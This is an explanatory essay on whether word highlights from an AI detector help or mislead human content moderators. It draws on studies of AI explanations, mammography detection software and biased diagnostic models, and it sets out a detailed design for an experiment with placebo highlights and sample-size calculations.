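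The form of the explanation also mattered. When the AI described its path in words, such as "left, up, right", people accepted about as many wrong suggestions as they did with no explanation. The description contained the same information, but following it through the maze was tedious. In another version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong suggestion. Only 15 people saw this version, so the rate might be above zero in a larger group.

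In large mazes, people also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is partly a choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. If moderators do the same, a strict quota would encourage overreliance, because time spent checking flags would make the quota harder to meet.

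These results support Fok and Weld's argument about verification, but they apply only partly to moderation. A long flagged conversation is like a large maze in that reading all of it takes effort. However, a wrong flag has no visible error like a path through a wall, and checking the red words in the chilli prompt doesn't reveal the mistake.

Another way to reduce overreliance is to make people think before they see the advice or its explanation, an approach called cognitive forcing. Vasconcelos and colleagues summarise an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues (2021) that tested this approach, for example by making people wait for the AI's explanation. People accepted a smaller share of the wrong advice, but also a smaller share of the right advice. They performed best with the versions they liked and trusted least.

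A review tool could apply the idea by hiding the red highlights until the moderator has read the conversation and entered a first decision. This would lose most of the time highlights save, since the moderator would already have found the relevant passage. It might still suit decisions where a mistake would be serious, such as permanent bans.

### What averages over many studies can hide

A 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues combined the results of many studies of AI explanations. Schoeffer and colleagues take it to imply that explanations did not significantly improve accuracy in most experiments, which agrees with most of the results above. But many studies are too small to detect a modest gain, so these results don't prove that explanations have no effect. AI explanations also include similar examples, charts and written reasons, so an average over all of them is weak evidence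 about highlighted words.

Bansal and colleagues reviewed eight earlier results, on tasks ranging from spotting fake reviews to predicting house prices. Explanations had improved people's performance, but in every case the AI alone would have done better. As in Lai and Tan's experiment, people could improve just by accepting the AI's advice more often.

In a moderation queue, relying on the machine alone would mean upholding every flag. If 80% of flags are right, and wrongly upholding a flag is as harmful as wrongly rejecting one, moderators with highlights must judge more than 80% of flagged texts correctly to do better.

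Averages over many studies also mix experiments in which the AI was right more or less often. Suppose highlights make people accept 5 percentage points more of the right advice and 5 points more of the wrong advice. If there are only two possible answers and the AI is right with probability *p*, accuracy changes by

5 × *p* − 5 × (1 − *p*) = 5 × (2*p* − 1) percentage points.

The same change in behaviour would therefore look quite different depending on where researchers measured it.

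| Where the highlights are used | Share of advice that is right | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Lai and Tan's hotel reviews | 87% | +3.7 points |
| Bansal's beer and book reviews | 84% | +3.4 points |
| Schoeffer's biographies | 57% | +0.7 points |
| A queue with 150 right flags out of 500 | 30% | −2.0 points |

A meta-analysis of the first three rows would find an average gain of 2.6 points, but a company with a queue like the one in the last row would still lose accuracy by adding highlights.

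## Marks on medical and security images

Since 1998, when the US Food and Drug Administration approved it, radiologists have used software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, the X-ray images used in breast cancer screening. The radiologist looks at the image and the marks, then either clears the woman or recalls her for more tests. A moderator judging highlighted text makes a similar decision, but researchers can check the radiologist's much more easily. Cancer registries later record which women had the disease, so researchers can count missed cancers and recalls of women without cancer over hundreds of thousands of real screenings.

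### Early promise and clinical results

Laboratory tests of the software looked encouraging. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 sets of mammograms with and without marks. Of these sets, 31 came from women whom the original readers had cleared but who were diagnosed with cancer before their next screening. The radiologists identified these cancers in 32.2% of readings without marks and 42.1% with them. But with marks, they also recalled more of the women without cancer, 23.9% compared with 16.9%.

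The radiologists' judgement barely improved. Their calculated sensitivity (*d′*) rose from 0.50 to 0.51, while their criterion (*c*) fell from 0.71 to 0.45. They found more cancers almost entirely because they had become more willing to recall anyone. The software had marked 73 of the 89 sets without cancer, so the presence of a mark was very weak evidence of cancer.

The first large comparison in ordinary clinics covered 222,135 women at 43 American facilities between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the facilities introduced computer-aided detection software during that time. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) later covered 323,973 women who had 625,625 digital mammograms between 2003 and 2009. Radiologists read about four-fifths of these mammograms with the software's marks.

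Doctors call the share of cancers caught "sensitivity" and the share of healthy women cleared "specificity". Sensitivity isn't the same as *d′*, because a radiologist could catch every cancer by recalling everyone. The last two columns of the table use the signal detection formulas, with cancer as the signal.

| | Cancers caught | Healthy women cleared | Recalled | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
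| Seven facilities, before marks | 80.4% | 90.2% | 10.1% | 2.15 | 0.22 |
| Same facilities, with marks | 84.0% | 87.2% | 13.2% | 2.13 | 0.07 |
| 2003–2009, no marks | 87.3% | 91.4% | 9.1% | 2.51 | 0.11 |
| 2003–2009, with marks | 85.3% | 91.6% | 8.7% | 2.43 | 0.16 |

At the seven facilities, the marks had the same effect as in the laboratory. Radiologists recalled more women, and *d′* barely changed. The fall in healthy women cleared was statistically significant, but the rise in cancers caught was not. Biopsies rose by almost 20%, and by one estimate the software led to about 157 recalls for each additional cancer found. The effect shrank over time. NEJM Clinician summarises a follow-up of 1.6 million mammograms up to 2006, in which recalls rose only from 8.4% to 8.9% and the share of cancers caught didn't change.

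Lehman's later study did not find the extra recalls seen earlier. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms both with and without the marks. The computerised aid had no measurable benefit, though it costs the US more than $400 million a year.

About one set in four showed cancer in the laboratory test, compared with about one mammogram in 200 in the clinic. Lehman and colleagues calculate that under the most optimistic assumption, that marks increase the number of cancers found by 20%, a radiologist would find one more cancer per 1,000 women but would have to dismiss between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks to do so. People who dismiss that many marks may stop paying attention to them. They also mention a large laboratory study of digital mammograms in which the marks neither improved nor worsened radiologists' decisions.

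The total of 4.1 per 1,000 also doesn't show a change in which cancers radiologists found. With marks, they found more tumours that hadn't spread into surrounding tissue (1.2 per 1,000, compared with 0.9) and slightly fewer invasive ones. The software was good at marking calcifications, the specks of calcium that often accompany non-invasive tumours. Similarly, if a moderation tool's detector recognises slurs more reliably than veiled threats, its highlights could lead moderators to catch more slurs and fewer threats while upholding the same number of flags.

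### Targets without a mark

The most worrying result in Lehman's study comes from 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with marks and some without. With marks, they caught only 83.3% of cancers, compared with 89.6% without, although they cleared slightly more healthy women. By the same formulas, *d′* was 2.29 with marks and 2.52 without, and *c* was 0.18 with marks and 0 without, so they were more reluctant to recall women when the mammograms were marked.

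That is the opposite of what happened at the seven facilities, and it suggests that marks can make people either more or less likely to flag something. Radiologists will recall more women if they take each mark as a warning, and fewer if they take the absence of a mark as reassurance. The crowd workers in Carton's experiment on toxic comments seemed to be reassured in this way when a comment had no red words.

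Lehman and colleagues urge caution about this result because it comes from a subgroup and the mammograms were not randomly assigned, so radiologists may have used the software more for difficult cases. They also cite a controlled study in which radiologists were significantly less likely to judge a visible tumour abnormal if the software had left it unmarked, except when the tumour had calcifications. Missing a visible tumour because the software did not mark it is an omission error.

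A radiologist may miss an unmarked tumour by never looking at it, or by looking at it and deciding that it's harmless. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* assigns these errors to a search stage and a decision stage. In its first experiment, people searched mammograms for masses, and a wrongly placed mark made them more likely to call a cancer benign even after they had found it. The same laboratory has seen this effect in only some of its experiments. Warning people about the harm that wrong marks can do made them rely less on the marks, and they still benefited from the correct ones.

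Related experiments used a written message instead of marks to indicate whether a mammogram might show cancer. People still relied on the message too much, but they missed fewer cancers when it was definite and appeared only as a warning than when every image came with a verdict. A review tool that labels parts of a conversation "no problem found" could therefore do more harm than one that only highlights suspicious parts.

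Airport security staff do a similar search. Weapons are very rare, X-ray images of bags are cluttered, and even experienced screeners miss more weapons than they should. A box drawn around a suspicious bottle could distract a screener from a knife at the other end of the bag. But a screener who is unsure about the bottle can have a colleague open the bag. Fok and Weld think an explanation needs to offer this kind of easy check, and moderators rarely have one when they need to know what a user meant.

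### Heatmaps from a biased model

The marks on mammograms show where the software has detected possible cancer, whereas a heatmap on an X-ray usually shows which parts of the image influenced the model's answer. In principle, doctors could use the heatmap to notice that a diagnosis is based on poor evidence, much as a moderator might notice that a detector reacted to "kill" in a question about Python.

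Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. They diagnosed two patients alone, then six with help from an AI model. The model was reasonably accurate for three of the six and deliberately biased for the other three. About half the participants also saw heatmaps.

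| What clinicians saw | Diagnostic accuracy | Change from working alone |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heatmap | 77.4% | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmap | 63.9% | −9.1 points |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by far more than the standard model raised it. The heatmap recovered only 2.3 of the lost points, which could easily be due to chance. The confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the true benefit could be larger, but even a 7.2-point gain would have left clinicians less accurate than they were with no AI.

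The faults in the heatmaps were obvious. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a model that predicted pneumonia if the patient was 80 or older. Its heatmap highlighted the bones, which show a patient's age, instead of the lungs. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it.

One reason may be that they didn't know what to look for. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that two-thirds of participants were unaware that AI models could be systematically biased against certain groups of patients. Jabbour also points out that clinicians have to understand how such an explanation works as well as what it shows. A clinician might take coloured bones for a technical quirk and not realise that the model had not used the lungs.

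The crowd workers in Schoeffer's experiment didn't get better at rejecting the AI's wrong answers either, even though they could read the gendered words it had supposedly relied on. Moderators should find words easier to judge than marks on an image, because anyone can read a word and ask whether it breaks a rule, but both experiments suggest that it's unsafe to rely on reviewers to detect a biased model from its highlights. A company can test for bias directly by comparing how often the detector is wrong for different groups of users.

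Heatmaps also added little when the model was good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of research on such explanations, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% after seeing the AI's prediction and 88.5% after also seeing a heatmap. The 0.8-point gain from the heatmap wasn't statistically significant, and some of it may have come from the extra time surgeons had with each scan, since they went through the three stages in order.

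### The Swedish screening trial

The best evidence in favour of marks comes from a randomised trial in Sweden that enrolled 105,934 women in 2021 and 2022. Half had standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, and half had screening supported by modern AI software. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results on accuracy. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) gives the numbers of cancers and readings.

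| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Share of cancers caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Unlike the older software, this system found more cancers without a significant rise in false alarms, and *d′* rose from about 2.8 to 3.0. It also cut the number of readings by 44%.

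Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but only about 11 fewer were found in that group before the next screening, a difference that could be due to chance. So most of the additional cancers would probably not have caused symptoms within two years, though finding them early may still help the women.

The trial also tested a whole system, and the marks were only one part of it. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the procedure in the most detail in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*. The software first gave each woman's images a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of the women at each level. One radiologist read the images scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start and had instructions to recall every woman in the top 1% unless the finding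 was an obvious false alarm.

Marks appeared only on images with scores of 8 or more, about 30% of the total. The researchers left them off the rest because needless marks could disturb the reading or cause false alarms. Radiologists had to read even the marked images without marks first and switch them on at the end.

Any of these parts could have produced the improvement. Springer Medicine reports that in the first analysis, the 1.2% of examinations in the extra-high-risk group contained 55.7% of the cancers found with AI support. The risk score and the instruction to recall these women may explain much of the gain, even if the marks had no effect. But these images also carried marks, as did nearly all the others that showed cancer, so the marks may also have been essential. The trial had no group with scores but no marks, so its results can't show whether the marks helped.

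The risk score probably helped by showing radiologists how likely cancer was, which marks cannot do. The researchers said they wanted to introduce "a beneficial bias" (Imaging Technology News, 2025). If radiologists know that cancer is very rare among low-risk images, they can demand stronger evidence before recalling a woman, and they can accept weaker evidence when the risk is high. In the first analysis, radiologists found cancer in 0.02% of women with scores from 1 to 7, 0.47% of those with scores of 8 or 9, and about 28% of the extra-high-risk group.

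With a *d′* of 3, the formula for the best criterion gives cutoffs of 2.8, 1.8 and 0.3 for these three groups. The formula treats a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally harmful, so no clinic should adopt these exact values, but they show how far a sensible reader's standard should move from one group to another. A moderation tool could give similar guidance by showing a score with each flag, if the company had checked how many flags at each score were correct.

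### From pictures to text

Highlights that do well in an experiment with an artificial mix of posts could fail in a real queue, just as the mammography software failed in clinics. But moderators see only posts that the detector has flagged, of which perhaps a third or more are real violations, while radiologists screen every woman's images, and nearly all are normal. Moderators should therefore have far fewer false alarms to dismiss for each real violation, and may be less inclined to ignore the highlights.

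A radiologist sees the whole image at a glance and can then search it in any order. A moderator has to read a conversation more or less from beginning to end, and a long one won't fit on the screen. Good highlights could therefore save more time in text than in an image. But skipping to a highlighted phrase is also riskier in text, because the moderator has no overall impression of what came before it.

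In text, what came before can also change what the red phrase means, as in the chilli case. On an X-ray, checking the marked spot carefully will often settle a question, because a tumour in one breast is still a tumour if the other is healthy.

The Swedish procedure of hiding the marks until the end of a first reading would suit text well, because context matters so much there. The procedure adds only a second look at an image, but on a long conversation it loses most of the time that highlights could save.

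Finally, the two kinds of software learn from different evidence. The developers of the Swedish system trained it on more than 10,000 marked, biopsy-confirmed cancers, including some that radiologists had overlooked on earlier mammograms. It could therefore learn to mark cancers that experts miss. No test like a biopsy can confirm that a message is a threat, so moderation detectors have to learn from people's judgments, including judgments that overlook threats.

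## A study that would settle the question

No experiment has yet had professional moderators judge flagged AI conversations with a real detector's highlights and reported the results separately for correct and incorrect flags. The Snapchat study tested professional moderators, but on short posts that people had highlighted by hand.

*ComplLLM* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test on chatbot conversations. In it, 232 online workers each judged 28 conversations as toxic or not, and everyone saw a recommendation based on the opinions of one demographic group. Accuracy was 49.8% with the recommendation alone. Adding another model's prediction didn't help (48.2%), but accuracy rose to 60.9% when people saw short written cues that a language model had picked out because the recommendation didn't already reflect them. However, the cues were phrases rather than highlights, and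 the correct answer was the majority vote of earlier annotators.

### Four versions of the review screen

The participants should be moderators who already apply the policy at work. They judge closed cases, so their decisions can't affect real users. Half the flagged texts are prompts and half are AI answers, and every moderator can scroll through the full conversation. The researchers randomly assign each moderator to one of four versions of the screen:

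- text only
- text and the detector's score, such as 0.83
- text, score and real highlights
- text, score and placebo highlights with the same amount of colour

| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Score against text only | The effect of the number |
| Real highlights against score alone | The effect of adding highlights to a tool that already displays a score |
| Placebo highlights against score alone | The effect of colour on the screen |
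| Real highlights against placebo highlights | The effect of colouring these particular words |

The deciding comparison is real highlights against score alone, on wrong flags, where better judgement and readier agreement have opposite effects.

Each moderator should keep the same version throughout, because someone who has seen placebo highlights may stop trusting real ones. Moderators should practise first, since some of the Snapchat moderators were slow with highlights until they got used to the material. The researchers should give both groups with highlights the same instructions, including a warning that the colour can be misleading, and explain the placebo afterwards.

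### Making a fair placebo

*Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) found only a few studies in this field that had used placebo explanations. In one of them, meaningless explanations strongly increased agreement with an AI classifier. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, recommends comparing explanations with random ones and with no explanation.

Without a placebo, such as random highlights, a study can make highlights look much better than they are. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, reanalysed Lai and Tan's hotel-review experiment. Adding a real heatmap to the machine's verdict raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, but adding a random one raised it by 7. Both heatmaps made people follow the machine more often, and the machine was more accurate than they were.

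As a placebo, Lai and Tan coloured random words, matching the number in the real heatmap. Moderators could probably spot this, because real highlights often cover whole phrases. A better method is to copy the highlighting pattern from another text, including the length of each highlighted passage, the shades and the rough position in the conversation. The words should also be about as long as those in the real highlights, since people give longer words more weight.

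The placebo highlight will sometimes fall on the words that decide the case, and the researchers should leave it there. If they always moved it, it would steer moderators away from the evidence on every correct flag, which would make real highlights look better by comparison.

On a wrong flag, both kinds of highlight mark innocent words, but the real ones usually mark words that look suspicious. If moderators uphold more wrong flags with real highlights than with placebos, the suspicious-looking words are influencing their decisions. If both kinds increase upholding equally, the colour alone explains the increase.

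### Three types of flagged text

| Type | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Right flag, decisive words marked | A request for a former partner's secret address is red | Whether good highlights help moderators catch violations |
| Right flag, other words marked | A joke about murdering a friend at chess is red, and the request for the address comes later in black | Whether moderators neglect unmarked text |
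| Wrong flag, innocent words marked | The chilli prompt | Whether highlights talk moderators into punishing innocent users |

The study should use highlighting mistakes that the detector makes in normal use. Random false highlights are easier to reject than the detector's typical ones, so a study that planted random ones would probably overstate how well moderators resist false highlights.

Wrong flags also differ in how suspicious the marked words look. On one Reddit forum, an automatic filter for transgender topics removed a comment because it found "tren" inside the word "entrenched". Highlighting those four letters would show moderators the mistake, whereas the red words in the chilli prompt seem to confirm the flag. Highlights may well help with the first kind of wrong flag and do harm with the second, so the average effect across both could be zero. Before the experiment, people who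 haven't read the rest of the conversation should therefore rate the marked words for how suspicious they look.

The researchers should also record how far each wrong flag was from the correct judgment. In the experiment on reporting illegal content, Sekwenz and colleagues found that arguments on both sides helped most when the AI had named a legal provision close to the right one. A similar error in moderation might be flagging a rude but allowed text as a threat.

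### The share of wrong flags

Ideally, the experiment has the same share of wrong flags as the company's real queue. Moderators adjust to what they usually see, so someone who finds that most flags in the experiment are wrong may start overturning more of them. A company can estimate the real share by having specialists review a random sample of flags without seeing the detector's output.

If 40% of the flags in the sample are wrong, each moderator can judge 100 texts, 40 with wrong flags and 60 with right ones. If only 10% are wrong, each moderator would need to judge 400 texts to see 40 wrong flags, which would take nearly seven hours at a minute per text. Spreading these texts over several days would be better than adding extra wrong flags to the queue.

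Other companies will have different shares of right and wrong flags. They can weight the results for each kind by their own shares, but only if moderators would behave the same way when the mix of flags is different. A smaller second experiment with a different mix would test that.

### Correct answers when moderators disagree

*The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) studied 4.3 million moderation actions from 24 Reddit communities, most of them political or controversial. About one in seven actions belonged to a disputed case, in which at least two moderators, human or automatic, took conflicting actions. Trolling, where the writer's intent is hard to read, made up a larger share of disputed cases than of undisputed ones.

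This figure doesn't measure how often two people would disagree. In 87% of the disputed sequences, a bot acted first and a person acted last, usually to restore a comment that the bot had removed. Only 7.8% began and ended with a person. Elsewhere, the paper reports that 53.9% of disputes involved only people, which is hard to reconcile with those numbers. The logs also don't include any disagreement that never surfaced because nobody looked at the comment a second time.

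Alipour and colleagues treated the last action in each case as correct. That standard is practical for millions of comments but too weak for this experiment, because the last moderator may simply have had more authority. When one moderator reversed another's decision, the one who reversed it had been a moderator for 51 days longer on average.

A panel of five policy specialists would provide a better standard. Each would read the full conversation without seeing the score or the highlights, decide the case alone and mark the words that settled it. If each specialist is right 85% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 97% of the time. Their mistakes won't be fully independent, since an unclear rule can mislead all five. But this shouldn't favour any version of the screen, because the same standard applies to all of them.

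The main analysis should use cases on which at least four of the five specialists agree. Cases that split them three to two should stay in the queue, because real moderators have to decide those too. The split cases can't be used to measure accuracy, because they have no dependable correct answer. They can still show whether highlights make moderators more likely to uphold a flag.

### What to measure

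The basic results are the shares of flags that moderators uphold for each of the three types of text. The researchers can use these to calculate sensitivity (*d′*) and the criterion (*c*) as before. They should also record the time spent on each text and which messages were on the screen, to help separate failures of search from failures of judgement.

To compare the harm, the company sets a number *w* before the study begins, which says how many times worse it is to uphold a wrong flag than to overturn a right one:

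total cost = *w* × (wrong flags upheld) + (right flags overturned).

The study shouldn't judge the highlights by moderators' opinions of them or by moderators' confidence. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), people were about as satisfied with placebo explanations as with useful ones, although the useful ones led to significantly higher scores on a puzzle. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) used language models in place of human readers and found that written explanations of energy forecasts made the models more confident but no more accurate. A placebo test traced the extra confidence to the presence of text rather than its content.

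A separate session can measure how often highlights change a moderator's mind. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, had people judge each text alone, then see the AI's advice, then decide again. This allows two measures:

- relative AI reliance = (wrong first answers corrected after right advice) / (all wrong first answers followed by right advice)
- relative self-reliance = (right first answers kept despite wrong advice) / (all right first answers followed by wrong advice)

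If the advice agrees with a person's first answer, we can't tell whether it influenced them. In moderation, the advice is always to uphold the flag, so we can measure its influence only on texts that the moderator first judged harmless.

Schemmer and colleagues tested word highlights on 199 people who judged 16 hotel reviews each. By design, half the advice was wrong.

| | Advice only | Advice with highlights |
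|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Final accuracy | 53.9% | 56.3% |

This is one of the more favourable results for highlights. People accepted more of the right advice, and although they rejected slightly less of the wrong advice, that drop wasn't statistically significant. But a moderation study most needs to rule out this kind of harm, and here the margin of error is about eight points, so the true drop could be as large as ten.

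One of the two measures can also improve while the other worsens. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people adopted more right advice when explanations included similar examples than when explanations were based on features of the case. However, people who saw similar examples were worse at resisting wrong advice than people who had no explanation.

This session has to be separate from the main experiment, because highlights can't save any searching once a moderator has judged the text.

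### Comparison with an ideal reviewer

Sensitivity and the criterion don't measure how many decisions a company could still improve. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares people with an imaginary rational reviewer who knows how often each kind of advice is right and always makes the best choice.

Suppose a moderator first judged 100 flagged texts harmless. Fifty are possible veiled threats, where the flag is right 80% of the time, and fifty contain swearing, where it is right 20% of the time. A rational reviewer would uphold all the flags in the first group and none in the second, and get 80 right. Suppose the moderator instead upholds 40 flags in the first group and 20 in the second.

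| | Flags upheld | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Follow every flag | 100 | 50 |
| Follow no flag | 0 | 50 |
| Rational reviewer | 50 | 80 |
| Rational reviewer who must uphold 60 flags | 60 | 74 |
| Real moderator | 60 | 62 |

The moderator falls 18 decisions short of the ideal. Six of these come from upholding too many flags, because even the rational reviewer would lose six if required to uphold 60. Guo and colleagues call this reliance loss. The other 12 come from upholding the wrong flags, which they call discrimination loss. Highlights that improve judgement reduce discrimination loss, but those that only increase agreement can add to reliance loss.

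The distinction changes how we read some earlier results. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations hadn't helped with the law school questions because people relied on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people did rely on it more than the rational reviewer would have, but this hurt their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions, which general warnings to trust it less wouldn't fix.

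Guo, Ustun and Hullman also prove that an explanation can't improve the decisions of a rational reviewer who already has the text and the detector's output. The software calculates the highlights from those two things, so the highlights add no new information. They can help only because real moderators are short of time or attention, or misjudge what they read.

The researchers can therefore check in advance whether highlights could help, by testing some moderators without highlights and estimating how far those moderators fall short of the rational reviewer. If the gap is small, even perfect highlights will make little difference. For the product reviews in Bansal's experiment, Guo and colleagues found that the highlights contained little useful information that people hadn't already used, so researchers could have predicted the disappointing result.

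The same paper disputes Fok and Weld's argument that an explanation has to let people verify the answer. Directing people to other information may be enough. For example, a phrase highlighted in red can help by prompting a moderator to scroll up, even if the phrase itself proves nothing.

If every text is unique, a program estimating the benchmark can match each one to its correct answer in hindsight and make the rational reviewer look infallible. To avoid this, the researchers should group similar texts, for instance by policy rule and score, and check the estimate on texts they didn't use to calculate it. The resulting estimate probably understates what an ideal reader could achieve, because two texts in the same group may still differ in ways that affect the correct answer.

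### How many moderators

Suppose moderators who see only the score overturn 60% of wrong flags, and the study has to detect a fall to 50% with highlights. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the number of independent judgements in each version is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.1² ≈ 385.

But judgements by the same moderator aren't independent, because some people overturn far more flags than others. The intraclass correlation, *ρ*, is the share of the variation that comes from such differences between people. If each moderator judges *m* wrong flags, the required number of judgements grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*. With *m* = 40 and *ρ* = 0.05, the factor is 2.95, so the study needs about 1,136 judgements, which takes 29 moderators.

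| Wrong flags per moderator | Judgements needed per version | Moderators needed per version |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 559 | 56 |
| 20 | 751 | 38 |
| 40 | 1,136 | 29 |
| 80 | 1,906 | 24 |

Testing four versions with 29 moderators each would require 116 people. If each person judged 100 texts at a minute per text, the work would take less than 200 hours in total, so finding enough moderators would be harder than paying them.

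The *ρ* of 0.05 is an assumption. It means that individual moderators' overturn rates typically differ from the average by about 11 percentage points. If *ρ* is 0.10, each version needs 48 moderators, so the researchers should estimate *ρ* in a pilot.

The effect of highlights may also vary from text to text, lowering the overturn rate by 30 points on one and raising it by 10 on another. Suppose this effect has a standard deviation of 20 points across texts. If every moderator judges the same 40 wrong flags, the chance of detecting an average fall of 10 points drops from 80% to about 55%, because the result depends heavily on which texts the researchers chose. If each moderator gets a random 40 from a pool of 400, the chance is about 77%. The larger pool takes more of the panel's time but no more of the moderators'. The statistical model should allow both the overturn rate and the effect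 of highlights to vary from text to text.

Detecting a smaller effect, such as a fall from 60% to 55%, would take a much larger study, with about 113 moderators per version. Correct flags with the wrong words highlighted would also be less common, so with 15 of them per moderator, the study could reliably detect only changes of about 11 percentage points or more.

A statistically nonsignificant result wouldn't prove that highlights are harmless. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them. The difference wasn't significant, but the confidence interval includes a drop of about eight percentage points.

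Lukassen and colleagues set a stricter standard for finding no effect, requiring at least 95% of the probability to lie within roughly five points of zero, a range they consider practically zero. With 29 moderators per version, even a measured difference of exactly zero would put only about 84% of the probability in that range. The study would need about twice as many moderators to support the claim that highlights make no difference. The researchers should publish the range and the deciding comparison before they collect data, so that they can't pick whichever result looks best.

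### A trial with fixed hours

If highlights save time, moderators could use that time to make better decisions. The main experiment can't test this, because everyone judges the same number of texts. A second trial should give two groups the same working hours and the same queue. One group sees only the score, and the other also sees real highlights. Moderators use any leftover time for second opinions. After the shift, the researchers add up the harm from all mistakes, including violations that nobody had time to review.

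Suppose a moderator reviews 480 flags in eight hours, at 60 seconds each, and 40% of the flags are wrong. Suppose highlights cut the time to 50 seconds per flag, which saves 80 minutes, but lower the share of wrong flags overturned from 60% to 50%. The moderator would then uphold 19 more flags against innocent users.

The 80 minutes are enough for second opinions on 80 upheld flags. If moderators with highlights uphold 90% of right flags, a random 80 of the flags they uphold will include about 22 wrong ones. A colleague without highlights who overturns 60% of these will clear 13 users, fewer than the 19 whom the highlights harmed. If the colleague also overturns 15% of right flags, the second opinions will add about nine mistakes. Sending only doubtful cases for a second opinion would probably work better, and the trial could test that too.

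A company with a backlog might do better to spend the extra reviewing time on new flags. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* simulated moderators who reviewed the most hateful and popular tweets first. About 1,000 moderators were enough to prevent most of the exposure to hateful German tweets, but Arabic tweets required at least ten times as many. Extra reviewing time is therefore worth more in some queues than in others.

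### A follow-up over several weeks

Over time, moderators might learn to ignore bad highlights, or they might come to depend on highlighting. A follow-up of about eight weeks could test this by adding texts with known answers to the normal queue. Four wrongly flagged texts a day would give each moderator 40 every two working weeks, enough to compare the first two weeks with the last two. The company should handle these texts separately so that no decision about them affects a real user. In a final week without highlights, the researchers could check whether moderators who had used them search less thoroughly than those who never had.

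Moderators could also learn what kinds of mistakes the detector makes. To test this, the researchers can show them new texts and ask whether the detector's flag is likely to be right. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) used a similar measure after teaching people where a language model tends to fail, and they got better at predicting its errors. But someone may know that a model is unreliable on a question and still not know the answer, and an earlier experiment with such lessons had found no gain in the accuracy of people's answers.

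### How to read the results

| Real highlights compared with score alone | Placebo highlights compared with score alone | Best-supported answer |
|---|---|---|
| More wrong flags overturned, at least as many right flags upheld | No such gain | Highlights improve judgement |
| Fewer wrong flags overturned, more right flags upheld, *d′* about the same | A similar change | Colour makes moderators agree with the detector |
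| Fewer wrong flags overturned, more right flags upheld, *d′* about the same | Little change | Suspicious-looking words make moderators agree |
| More right flags upheld when the decisive words are red, fewer when other words are | Fewer right flags upheld | Moderators neglect unmarked text |
| More wrong flags overturned, fewer right flags upheld, *d′* about the same | Any result | Highlights make moderators more sceptical of the detector |
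| Less time, all differences in decisions within five points | Any result | Highlights save time without changing decisions much |

Highlights could also improve both judgement and agreement with the flags. Suppose the share of right flags upheld rises from 85% to 97%, and the share of wrong flags upheld rises from 40% to 45%. *d′* then increases from 1.29 to 2.01, a large improvement. In a queue with 60 right flags and 40 wrong ones, moderators would catch about seven more violations but also uphold two more wrong flags, punishing innocent users. The highlights would reduce total harm unless upholding a wrong flag is more than 3.6 times as harmful as overturning a right one.
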